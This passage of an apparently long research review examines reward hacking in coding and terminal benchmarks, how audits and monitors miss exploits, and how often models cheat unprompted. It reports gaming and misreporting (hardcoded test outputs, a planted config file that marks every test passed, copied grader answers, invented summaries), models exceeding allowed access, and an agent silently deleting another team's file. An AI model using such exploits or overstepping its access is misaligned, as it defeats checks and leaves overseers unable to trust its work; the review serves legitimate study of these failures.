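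The probes can overstate the rate by counting acceptable patches as exploits. In another Django task, the gold patch handles any empty collection of fields, while one of Sonnet 4's patches handles only an empty list, the only case the issue mentions. Rajan called this patch borderline. Three of Sonnet 4's 11 hackable tasks had only borderline patches, and without them the rate is 8 of 49, or 16.3 percent. No person read the 179 Sonnet 5.5 patches that differed from the gold patch, so its 57.8 percent could include many acceptable fixes. The 21.8 percent in the last column is a more cautious estimate.

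The sample was also small and not random. Even a random sample of 49 tasks would give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 13 to 36 percent for Sonnet 4's rate. The other ten projects in the benchmark might have stricter or looser tests.

### Do weak tests raise real scores?

Rajan also looked for signs that weak tests raise models' reported scores, using the results of 134 systems submitted to SWE-bench. The systems' pass rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on the 28 tasks that Sonnet 5.5 had hacked in its first run than on other tasks of similar difficulty.

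Most of that gap probably arises because some tasks are easier to pass, honestly or not, and an attacker can only hack a task that it can pass. When Rajan compared the hackable tasks with other tasks the attacker had passed, the difference was no longer statistically significant for a single run (p = 0.09). It was significant after pooling three runs (p = 0.014), but by then 35 of the 39 passable tasks were hackable, which left only four for comparison.

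Direct checks of submitted work give lower rates. On DeepSWE 1.1, a coding benchmark from 2026, Rajan probed 1,344 passing patches from five leading models and confirmed 12 as wrong, or 0.9 percent. This is a minimum, because a patch counted as wrong only if it differed from the gold patch on a stated requirement and then failed three reviews by models. Rajan notes that another audit, TestJack, rejected 43.5 percent of passing DeepSWE attempts, but it used different models, different attempts and a different rule for confirming an error. These estimates are so far apart that the share of passing submissions that are wrong remains very uncertain.

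### Attacks on the repaired SWE-bench Pro

The November 2026 version of Rajan's paper also covers SWE-bench Pro V2, which had already received 404 hours of engineering work. Sonnet 5.5 attempted each of 100 sampled tasks twice, once with only the information an agent normally gets and once with access to the tests as well. A passing patch counted as an exploit only if it failed an additional test that the gold patch passed. By this rule, 23 of the 100 tasks were hackable. In another 35, Sonnet 5.5's patch passed but the additional tests could not settle whether it was correct, and Rajan did not count these as hackable.

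Some of the exploits are crude. One task required code that rewrites search queries, and the attacker submitted a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Another required a security option that rejects untrusted arguments, and the attacker's version rejected only the two arguments in the tests.

If the sample is representative, about 150 of the 642 tasks are still hackable, with a 95 percent interval from roughly 100 to 210. The repair team had identified insufficient tests as the main defect in 34 tasks. The engineers spent their time on problems that models had flagged. A model had read every task, looking for changed behaviour that no test exercised, but it didn't run anything and evidently overlooked many weak tests too.

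The 57.8 and 23 percent figures don't establish that SWE-bench Pro V2 is better protected than SWE-bench Verified, because the attacks were run under different conditions. On Verified, the attacker could try three patches and saw part of the gold patch, and the rule for confirming an exploit was looser. Rajan also did not run the same attack on the original SWE-bench Pro, so the effect of the repair on these exploits is unknown.

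### The audit of 1,860 terminal tasks

A larger audit, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), covers 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks. In each task, an agent types commands into a computer's terminal to do something such as set up a server or repair a script. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were told to pass each task's verifier without doing the work, and they could not read the verifier's code.

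In all, 4,848 attempts passed, and an LLM judge classified 3,632 of them as exploits. The paper reports 409 hackable environments, 22 percent of the total. In one environment, the agent had to make a service wait for a disk to be available at startup. The verifier only searched the configuration file for a certain line, so the agent added the line as a comment, which has no effect. In another, the agent had to write a script that copies a disk image. It created a second name for the same file instead, and the verifier found two identical files.

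Only part of this audit covers tests that people had checked, because 1,376 of the tasks came from SETA, an automatically generated collection. The best evidence about human review comes from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a widely used set of 89 tasks. The Terminal-Bench team (2025) released it partly because they were dissatisfied with their verification of the first version. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team ran an attacker on the tasks once and that people reviewed what it did. Zeng and colleagues still count 47 of the 89 tasks as hackable.

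That number needs caution because two earlier papers by overlapping groups of researchers report much lower ones. The first, *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026), released the exploits as a dataset.

| Paper | Tasks | Hackable | Hackable in Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bercovich and colleagues, April 2026 | 1,860 | 331 (18%) | 14 of 89 |
| Zhong and colleagues, June 2026 | 1,968 | 323 (16%) | 13 of 89 |
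| Zeng and colleagues, October 2026 | 1,860 | 409 (22%) | 47 of 89 |

The totals in the second column differ because some tasks appear in more than one benchmark. Terminal-Bench 2.0 shares 88 tasks with the original Terminal-Bench, and another collection shares 20. Counting those 108 tasks twice raises the total from 1,860 to 1,968.

The counts of hackable tasks differ partly because some researchers confirmed them more strictly than others. Bercovich and colleagues found 395 candidates in more than 40,000 attempts, attacked those again with more attempts per task, and kept the 331 they could confirm. The rise from 323 to 409 between the June and October papers is harder to explain. Both papers name the same three attacking models and report the same 4,848 passing attempts, 3,632 exploits and 238 hackable tasks in SETA. All 86 additional tasks come from the Terminal-Bench family, where the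 count rises from 85 to 171. The same number of exploits can only cover more tasks if the researchers sorted or counted them differently, and Zeng and colleagues don't explain how in their account of the audit.

Until someone reconciles these figures, 13 or 14 of 89 is the safer estimate for those three attackers. That is about 15 percent of a benchmark that people had reviewed with the help of an attacker.

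The researchers also relied on an LLM judge to decide what counted as an exploit. They manually checked the first 49 environments with a reported exploit and found no false positives, but those may not be typical of the rest.

A later round of human review left some flaws in place. *Terminal-Bench 2.1* revised 28 of the 89 tasks after a review by its user community, according to *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026). Rajan reconstructed 142 passing runs from the Terminal-Bench 2 leaderboard and found four wrong solutions, on two tasks. One task asked for a program that draws random samples from any suitable distribution, but the verifier tried only the standard bell curve, so a program that failed on skewed distributions passed. Version 2.1 did not fix the flaws that let any of the four pass. The models were doing the tasks normally, and Rajan chose the tasks mostly because their tests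 looked thin.

### Flaws in the shared scoring software

An attacker can also target the software that runs the tests instead of the individual tests. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built BenchJack, which uses a coding agent to do this. The agent works out how a benchmark produces its scores, searches the code for eight known types of flaw, then writes an exploit and runs it through the benchmark's official entry point. On nine of ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, the exploits got nearly perfect scores without solving any tasks.

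BenchJack exploited SWE-bench Verified with nine lines of code. Before scoring a patch, the benchmark restores the test files it knows about but leaves other files the agent has added. The testing program automatically loads settings from a file with a particular name. BenchJack's patch added a file with that name, which instructed the program to report every test as passed.

These rates of nearly 100 percent measure something different from Rajan's, because one flaw in shared software can expose every task in a benchmark, however good the tests are. BenchJack reported 219 flaws, but many affect only one task, and some could not be exploited for a reward unless combined with others.

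The results are also weak evidence of how carefully people had read the tests, because the developers who screened SWE-bench Verified rated issue descriptions and tests, and OpenAI had not asked them to look for ways to take over the scoring program. OpenAI's February 2026 audit found tests that reject correct solutions, though Wang and colleagues cite it as evidence that flawed tests let incorrect solutions pass.

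### Where the attacks failed

Attacks on some verifiers rarely succeeded. Rajan tried the same kind of one-attempt attacks on three other recent benchmarks and found exploits in 9 of 112 tasks in DeepSWE 1.1, 2 of 62 in Terminal-Bench 4.1 and 1 of 67 in Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1. On the two Terminal-Bench sets, the attacker succeeded only when it could read the verifier.

Rajan also tried a more persistent attacker on Terminal-Bench-Science, which checks scientific results such as fitted parameters or reconstructed maps. The attacker was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet 5.5 for up to an hour per task. Its instructions were to work out what the grader probably checked, build an imitation of it and try at least three kinds of attack, without reading the tests or tampering with the scoring. It failed to hack any of the 61 tasks it finished. An attacker that could hack 5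 percent of such tasks would fail on all 61 only about 4 percent of the time, so this attacker's true success rate is probably low.

But some of those graders did have flaws. Rajan took the correct outputs for 40 of the tasks, damaged them in known ways (for example by scaling the numbers, adding noise or shuffling rows), and ran the resulting 780 versions through the real graders. Five graders accepted clearly wrong outputs. One checked only the number of rows in a table and its minimum value, so it gave full marks even when the locations of the optimum were missing. Another accepted a map with every value 34 percent too high. The persistent attacker had finished four of these five tasks and hacked none of them.

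No model chose the damaged outputs, so this method found flaws that a capable attacker had missed. The attacker was looking for a way to avoid the work. Damaging a correct answer tests how wrong it can get before the grader rejects it, which is hard for an attacker to try without the correct answer.

### What people find when they look for weak tests

People find weak tests when asked to look for them. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a July 2026 audit of the original SWE-bench Pro. An automatic filter first flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents that could access the code and run tests then investigated these tasks, and a researcher made the final decision on each. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed every flagged task.

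The engineers marked 249 tasks as broken, while the agents and the researcher marked 200. The biggest difference was in tests that covered too little of the requested change, so incomplete fixes could pass. For about 69 tasks, or 9.4 percent of the benchmark, this was the label the engineers chose most often. In the agents' review, about 30 tasks, or 4.1 percent, fell into that category.

This is the strongest evidence against the idea that models are simply better at finding such flaws, but it has limits. The engineers saw only tasks that the filter had already flagged, and they could consult the filter's analysis after forming an opinion. OpenAI also does not report whether anyone wrote an incomplete fix that passed the tests for each of those 69 tasks, so some of the labels may be wrong.

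People have also found exploits that models missed. Zhong and colleagues collected published ways of cheating on terminal and programming benchmarks and concluded that some of the human discoveries required creative leaps that agents were not yet making. Their paper is from June 2026, so newer models may have caught up.

In these studies, how tests are checked matters at least as much as who checks them. The models that read SWE-bench Pro tasks missed many weak tests, and so did the people. Sonnet 5.5 found 23 hackable tasks in a sample of 100 by writing wrong patches and running them. An engineer could do the same, but far more slowly. None of these studies gave a team of human attackers the same tasks, instructions and time.

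## Why do human reviewers miss these exploits?

To approve a verifier safely, a reviewer has to think of every kind of wrong answer it would accept, while a model in training has to find only one. This explains many of the misses, but people also approve wrong work they have in front of them and sometimes dismiss correct warnings.

### A reviewer needs every flaw and training needs one

Tests check a program on only some of its possible inputs, so a wrong program can pass. For example, a function that takes ten yes-or-no answers and returns a yes or no has 1,024 possible inputs. If 20 tests each check a different input, 2^1004 functions pass, and only one of them is correct on every input. Most of the others are absurd, and no model would ever submit them. The reviewer has to guess which wrong functions a model might submit, usually before any model has tried the task.

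The flaw may also lie outside the tests. *Steering RL Training*, a study of ways to discourage reward hacking, describes a coding environment that loads its tests before it runs the model's answer, so the answer can replace the function that runs the tests. The study describes this loophole as similar to mistakes researchers could make. A reviewer would notice it only by thinking about the order in which the code runs.

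Reviewers who read transcripts instead depend on the exploit turning up in their sample. Suppose a model uses an exploit in 0.1 percent of its attempts, and a reviewer reads 500 transcripts chosen at random. The chance that none of them contains the exploit is

(1 − 0.001)^500 ≈ 0.61.

In 100,000 attempts, however, the exploit appears about 100 times. If the training algorithm compares attempts in groups of 64, about 97 of the roughly 1,560 groups will contain it. On a hard task, an attempt that uses the exploit may be the only one in its group to pass, and training then reinforces the exploit.

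| Share of attempts with the exploit | Chance that 500 random transcripts contain none | Expected number in 100,000 attempts | Transcripts needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 95% | 10 | 30,000 |
| 0.05% | 78% | 50 | 6,000 |
| 0.1% | 61% | 100 | 3,000 |
| 0.2% | 37% | 200 | 1,500 |
| 1% | 0.7% | 1,000 | 300 |

These low rates are realistic. The first two rows match how often Mythos Preview succeeded in getting around network restrictions during training and how often it tried. Anthropic also found that in about 0.2 percent of training episodes, the model responded to a block by giving itself more access inside its workspace, for example by recovering information that the task had deliberately hidden. A sample of 500 is not unusually small either. For its whole alignment assessment of the model, Anthropic had experts read "hundreds or thousands" of transcripts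 themselves.

Reading at random works well once an exploit reaches 1 percent, but by then training may already be spreading it. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) taught a model about several ways to hack rewards, then trained it in coding environments from Anthropic's production training. The model used the exploits less than 1 percent of the time at first, but learned to use them as training went on. The experiment shows that an exploit that starts out rare can spread during training, though it doesn't show how often a model would discover such exploits unaided, because the researchers had supplied the ideas.

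People who try out a nearly finished model can also miss exploits that occur rarely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed coding tests by returning the expected values or by changing the tests to match its code. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* (2025), user testing did not reveal this, because it was infrequent in normal use and mostly happened after several attempts at a problem. Automated classifiers found it in the training transcripts.

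Reviewers miss some exploits because of how they choose which transcripts to read. Exploits tend to cluster in particular tasks. METR found that o3 used an exploit in every run of one task and hardly any elsewhere. If a model exploits one environment in 1,000 on every attempt, the overall rate is 0.1 percent, and a random sample of 500 transcripts will probably miss it. A reviewer who reads one transcript from each environment is certain to read one that contains the exploit, but must still recognise it.

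### Wrong work can look right

Two controlled studies from 2024 measured how well people judge a model's work. The models used are long out of date, but the reviewers' working conditions are still common.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model against a reward model fitted to people's judgements. If people share a weakness, the reward model can learn it, and training will favour answers that exploit it.

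The researchers trained small models on two kinds of task. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. They used three rewards:

- For some of the story training, a reward model imitated people's verdicts on arguments like these.
- For the rest, a reward model imitated the preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers.
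- For programming, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest of the problem's tests. The researchers chose this rule after a pilot study in which people judged each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own.

Thirty-five freelancers judged answers about the stories and had three minutes for each. Ten students with Python experience judged programs and had ten minutes for each, during which they could write tests and run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. The work covered 250 questions per task and came from the model both before and after training. Reviewers didn't know which version they were judging, and nobody saw the same question twice.

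| Task and reward | Rise in approval of all answers, in percentage points | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, imitated verdicts | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The answers themselves had hardly improved. The last two columns cover only the questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise doesn't come from a change in which questions it failed.

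The students spent slightly longer on each program from the trained model than on each one from the original model (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not putting in less effort. But wrong programs from the trained model could pass all three to five of a student's tests, while wrong programs from the original model typically failed the first. One program passed every test its reviewer wrote but only 26.8 percent of the benchmark's own tests. The trained model's code was also harder to follow, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students had to rely even more on tests. It also contained fewer of the errors students usually looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

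Training had favoured programs that pass simple tests, and the students also used simple tests to check them. A human check like this adds little protection because it misses nearly the same errors as the verifier.

Wen and colleagues presented their result as a side effect of ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* During training, the software cut each story off so early that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88 percent of the questions had become impossible to answer. The reward models received none of the story. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward models could only favour answers that sounded right. Wen told the critics that human judges in earlier research hadn't seen the whole story either, and they reply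 that those judges had other help.

They then reran the Chatbot Arena version with the full stories, a newer model and a prompt that asked it to reason first. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, with no sign of reward hacking. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but the reward hacking did not return, so the cuts alone may not explain the original result. They did not rerun the other two versions or the human study. They also note that the software limited programming answers to 384 tokens (words or pieces of words), which may have encouraged the dense code that the students found hard to read.

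This critique seriously weakens the claim that normal RLHF makes models misleading, but it has less effect on the measurements of the human reviewers. They approved 30 to 47 percent of the wrong answers even before the training in question, and more after a model had trained against a faulty reward. Environment reviewers are meant to catch faulty rewards, so an experiment whose reward turned out to be badly flawed is still relevant to their work.

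The second study, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), gave reviewers much more time. OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. It also asked them to check that a model acting as a critic missed the bug at least once in three tries, which made the bugs harder to find for models as well as for people.

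Other contractors then reviewed the code. They had a median of five years' Python experience, could run the code and look things up in manuals, and took a median of about 50 minutes per example. Ordinary ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a relative of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to criticise code, both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did.

McAleese and colleagues give three reasons, in order of importance. The contractors made fewer comments, they sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge (of a particular software library, for instance), and some of the bugs were hard to spot. The researchers acknowledge that some people could surely have beaten these models. They also used short pieces of code with bugs that people had planted, which may differ from exploits that survive in training because a verifier has accepted them.

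OpenAI also ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first annotator had rated "flawless". Whenever the critic reported a problem, a person looked at the answer again, and in 24 percent of those cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered its rating. Without a critic, second annotators rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6 percent of the time. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first covers only answers the critic had flagged. Still, the first annotators had approved answers with problems that people could recognise once the critic pointed them out.

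Later comparisons do not all favour the models. In OpenAI's July 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro, engineers labelled more tasks as having insufficient test coverage than the agents and the researcher did.

Automatic reviewers also have trouble with plausible exploits. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) describes a test of a key part of its training monitor on realistic exploits. The monitor caught about 90 percent of them often enough to raise a serious alarm. It did not reliably catch some exploits in which the model did only the part of the task that would count towards the score. It also struggled with one in which the model stated a wrong answer so confidently that a grader accepted it. In another case, the monitor treated the model's attempt to use a tool in an unsupported way as inefficiency. A person reading quickly might well have made the same mistakes.

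### More transcripts and flags than people can handle

Human reviewers miss some exploits because there is too much text for them to read. In 2026 Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs that its models had reached the internet without permission, after a quicker scan of about 141,000 had missed one incident. A first pass picked out 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. At one minute per transcript, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to read the 9.2 million and 4,000 years to read all 481 million. The search was not for reward hacking, but the transcripts included training runs, so a reviewer looking for exploits in those runs would have to search the same text.

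Anthropic has described how its own review fell behind. It did not detect Claude 3.7 Sonnet's tendency to hack rewards until late in training, and afterwards it began building tools to monitor what models learn. These grew from a few classifiers into an automatic review system. By spring 2026 that system could no longer keep up with new environments, and Anthropic reports that reward hacks and misconfigurations were appearing faster than it could filter or fix them.

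One consequence came in February, when Anthropic threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview. Its April risk update acknowledges that the review let through some problematic environments, which the model then trained on. The review also caught numerous problems, but Anthropic had not measured how effective it was, so nobody knew what share of the flaws it found.

Staff also discovered that some reward code had access to the models' private reasoning. Anthropic tries to prevent this, because rewarding the reasoning could teach a model to hide it. The error affected about 8 percent of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. While tracing it to several misconfigurations, staff found other faults in code that had become disorderly over time.

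During the month-long freeze in April, Anthropic flagged more than 10 percent of its environments. One group rebuilt the underlying software while the people responsible for each environment tested and repaired their environments. Anthropic introduced a common specification for rewards and environments, rebuilt the review process, and required a new certification for every repaired environment before it returned to training.

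Even so, the detection system missed some flawed environments, and reviewers wrongly dismissed its flags on others. Anthropic does not explain why. Reviewers may not have understood the environment well enough to judge the flag, or they may have seen so many false alarms that they stopped taking flags seriously.

An invented example shows how easily the second could happen. Suppose a company has 1,000 environments and 10 percent of them are flawed. Its monitor flags 80 percent of the flawed ones but also wrongly flags 20 percent of the sound ones.

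| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Sound | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

Only 80 of the 260 flags are correct, or 31 percent. A reviewer who dismissed every flag without reading it would be right 69 percent of the time but leave all 100 flawed environments in use. A more careful reviewer who wrongly dismissed a quarter of the correct flags would still leave 40 flawed environments in use: the 20 that the monitor missed and 20 that it had flagged.

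Catching more flaws would barely raise the share of the monitor's flags that are right. Even if it caught every flaw, that share would be 36 percent. Reducing false alarms would help more. If the monitor still caught 80 percent of flaws but raised false alarms on only 5 percent of sound environments, the share would be 64 percent. The share also falls as the environments improve. If repairs cut the proportion of flawed environments from 10 to 2 percent and the monitor stayed the same, only 16 of its 212 flags would be right, or about 8 percent.

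A monitor that raises fewer false alarms will often miss more real problems. McAleese and colleagues found that their critics that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT reported fewer invented bugs than it did alone, so human judgement removed some of the false alarms. But they had most of an hour for each example, and a reviewer with hundreds of flags to check is unlikely to have that long.

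### Would more time and better tools be enough?

Someone could object that these are failures of staffing and tools, and that careful people with enough time would catch the exploits. Wen and colleagues' method lends this some support. The study relied on groups of three to five people with no time limit for the correct answers to its story questions. Its reviewers had three minutes for a story of about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read.

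The CriticGPT study also partly supports the objection. Contractors missed bugs mainly because of short reviews and gaps in knowledge, and an employer can address both. Contractors with CriticGPT's help wrote substantially more thorough reviews than those working alone. Anthropic's freeze is similar evidence, since the company found and fixed many flawed environments after it stopped adding new ones, although it rebuilt its tools in the same month.

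OpenAI's contractors had 50 minutes and could run the code, but they still did not match the models. In SWE-Bench Pro V2, at least 23 of 100 sampled tasks were still hackable after 404 hours of engineering work, though the engineers had mostly been looking for other faults. These results rule out haste as the only cause. They don't show how much extra time would help, because neither project varied how much time reviewers had for the same work.

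Reviewers can miss rare exploits because finding one takes more reading than they have time for. If an exploit appears in 0.01 percent of attempts, people need to read about 30,000 random transcripts for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. At five minutes each, that is 2,500 hours, or more than a year's work for one person. The model keeps changing during training, so a review that finds no exploits soon goes out of date. More reviewers would help, but they would still need a tool to choose which transcripts to read, and checking its false alarms would take up part of the time it saved.

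Extra time also helps little if the reviewer only repeats the verifier's checks. A student in Wen and colleagues' study who wrote ten more simple tests would probably have seen most of them pass. Testing a very large number or an awkward input would have been more useful, because the model's reward did not depend on handling those correctly.

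## Do more capable models find and use more exploits?

Newer models find more exploits when told to look for them. It is less clear that they use more exploits when told only to do the task, and some of the latest models appear to use fewer.

NIST, the US standards agency that CAISI belongs to, warns evaluators about loopholes because models are getting better at solving problems and may have learned to hack rewards during training. Better problem-solving helps a model find exploits, and learned reward hacking makes it more inclined to use them. A capable model may notice an exploit and not use it, while a weak one may use every exploit it stumbles on. Elicited exploits mostly measure ability, and spontaneous exploits depend on both ability and inclination.

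### What models find when told to look

In Rajan's audit of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 5.5 found exploits in more than twice as many tasks as Claude Sonnet 4 did with the same tests and prompt. Wang and colleagues' coding agent went beyond single tests and took over the scoring of whole benchmarks. Rogero writes that several sources have seen the steps in exploits become more numerous and more complicated. But a capable model can still fail, as Sonnet 5.5 did on Rajan's scientific tasks.

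EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, studied much weaker models and found that these small open models learned exploits slowly or not at all unless prompted to look for them.

This is to be expected, because training can only reinforce an exploit that the model has already tried. Suppose a small model finds an exploit once in 10,000 attempts, and the training algorithm compares attempts in groups of 64. The chance that a group contains the exploit is 1 − 0.9999^64, or about 0.6 percent. If a prompt raises the model's rate to one attempt in 20, the chance rises to about 96 percent, and training can reinforce the exploit in almost every group.

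The absence of reward hacking in a small model during training is therefore weak evidence that a large model would not hack the same environment. Experiments that give the model the hint can instead overstate how readily it would hack on its own, because they skip discovering the exploit, the step small models find hardest.

### How often models use exploits unasked

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks such as analysing logs, processing data and speeding up programs. Every task had an honest solution, and the prompt mentioned neither cheating nor oversight. In one task, the model had to pick out certain ID numbers from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps if done honestly. OpenAI's o3 listed the folder's contents, found the grader's file of precomputed answers, and copied them in two steps. Thaman used fixed rules to search the record of each run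 for exploits like this one. A separate program checked the answers, so a run could be correct and still count as an exploit.

Exploit rates ranged from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the older and less capable of the two. DeepSeek-V3 has the same architecture and pretraining as R1-Zero but had an exploit rate of only 0.6 percent. After pretraining, DeepSeek trained V3 mainly on example answers, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. Because all of their training after pretraining differed, the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, but it shows that two models from the same base can behave very differently.

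Thaman then blocked many of the shortcuts, for example by removing the grader's files from the workspace. The exploit rate fell by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7 percent. The models completed just as many tasks as before, so they had evidently been using exploits on work they could do honestly.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, May 2026) looked at a wider range of behaviour, using eight settings in which an unintended action scores well. In one, the model has to answer a set of questions, but the file containing one of them is empty. The prompt explains that a program will loosely check that every question has an answer in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the empty file, read the scoring code and made up a summary of an article that did not exist. In another setting, the model plays a salesperson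 who can reach a quota only by logging an invalid sale.

All the leading models the researchers tested gamed the task at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 did it most, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did it least. The researchers also compared four pairs of open models. In each pair, the second model was a version of the first with further training that included reinforcement learning on reasoning. The second model gamed the task more often in every pair, with increases ranging from 32 to 170 percent. The average increase was 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent in the others.

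Some of that rise reflects greater ability. The researchers noticed that the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough in the more complicated settings to cheat. For example, a model that fails to open the files won't get as far as inventing a summary, even if it would otherwise do so.

The researchers also varied how long a model could reason before acting, which changes its ability without changing its training. For the Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the low setting allowed 2,480 tokens and the high one 16,000. On average across the eight tasks, all six models gamed the tasks more on the high setting, although the error bars overlapped for three of them. Extra reasoning seems to give a model more chances to spot an exploit and also more chances to decide against using it. In the sales task, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated more at higher effort, while the Claude models cheated less.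 Both Claude models had their highest rates, or tied for them, with no reasoning at all.

Two other benchmarks add to the disagreement. ImpossibleBench gives a model a programming problem whose visible tests contain one wrong answer. Every correct program fails that test, so any program that passes all the tests is an exploit. A model must be clever enough to satisfy the false requirement, and a weak model may fail to do so. SpecBench found that stronger models hacked less.

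### Why the results conflict

These studies give models different reasons to cheat. Let h be the chance that a model completes a task honestly, s the chance that it notices an exploit, and w the chance that it uses an exploit it has noticed. If it turns to exploits only when honest work fails, the rate at which it uses them is

(1 − h) · s · w.

A more capable model has a higher h, which lowers the rate, and a higher s, which raises it. The inclination w depends on training and instructions, and it can be higher or lower in a more capable model.

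Suppose a weaker model completes 40 percent of ordinary tasks honestly and notices an exploit 20 percent of the time, while a stronger model completes 90 percent and notices an exploit 60 percent of the time. Both normally use half of the exploits they notice. When the prompt forbids exploits, the weaker model, which follows instructions poorly, still uses 40 percent of those it notices, while the stronger model uses 10 percent.

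| Invented benchmark | Weaker model's exploit rate | Stronger model's exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks | 6% | 3% |
| Impossible tasks | 10% | 30% |
| Impossible tasks, with a rule against cheating | 8% | 6% |

The ranking of the two models reverses twice, so a benchmark of ordinary tasks and one of impossible tasks could disagree about them and both be right. The formula is too simple because it assumes that models always try the honest way first. For example, o3 copied the ID numbers even though an honest but longer route was open.

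Some evidence supports each part of this explanation. Thaman found that models that used almost no exploits on the standard tasks used more on harder versions. Exploits were also more common in longer chains of tasks, although longer chains offer more opportunities for exploits as well as being harder. Comparing chains of the same length partly avoids this problem. In chains of five tasks, the average exploit rate was 2.3 percent for small tasks and 8.1 percent for larger ones.

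A model's behaviour can change abruptly when it cannot complete a task within the rules. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which a model called Beam was allowed to access only certain systems. Beam stayed within those systems in all five attempts when the exercise could be solved that way, but went outside them in four of five attempts when it could not. Five attempts is very few, but a benchmark that contained only the solvable version would have found no violations.

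In several of the settings that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built, honest work also can't earn full marks. No honest salesperson can meet the quota, nobody can summarise a missing article, and the two programming settings each include a wrong test. Their results are therefore better evidence of how models behave in such settings than on ordinary tasks.

Instructions also affect how often models cheat, though not reliably. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking challenges with three different prompts and had all 1,518 transcripts audited. When the prompt had no rule against cheating, 37.1 percent of the passes involved it. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced what the paper calls "cheat propensity" from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. Eight models still passed some challenges by cheating,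 and four cheated more under a stricter prompt. The models also searched the web less and probed the testing system more.

Teammates' behavior can influence a model more than a written rule does. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), agents worked on problems from ImpossibleBench and were all told not to special-case the tests. They could write "ABORT" and explain why if they were unable to finish the task. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 percent cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. If teammates can change a model's cheating rate this much, a single rate leaves out a great deal.

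Researchers also disagree about what counts as an exploit. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) has 20 programming tasks so long that no combination of agent and model passed more than 30 percent of them on the first attempt. An LLM judge scored each of 1,300 attempts for suspicion from 0 to 1. A score of about 0.3 means that the agent took a first step that looks like an exploit, such as reading a solution file, and 0.85 or more means that the submitted work deliberately bypasses the verifier. A capable agent that inspects the verifier and then does the work properly would count as cheating at the lower threshold but not at the higher one.

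*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) classes an undeserved pass as reward hacking only if the transcript shows the improper method that earned it. In one clear case, an agent was supposed to write a test file but downloaded the original version, and details from that file appeared in its answer. If the transcript shows no such method, the paper counts the pass as a fault in the task or its verifier, although the pass could still be an exploit.

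### The December 2026 results

On 1 December 2026, the testing company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how leading models behave on its safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Twenty models have taken the test so far.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios come from 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each one five times. An agent can cheat by tampering with the scorer, reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

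| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
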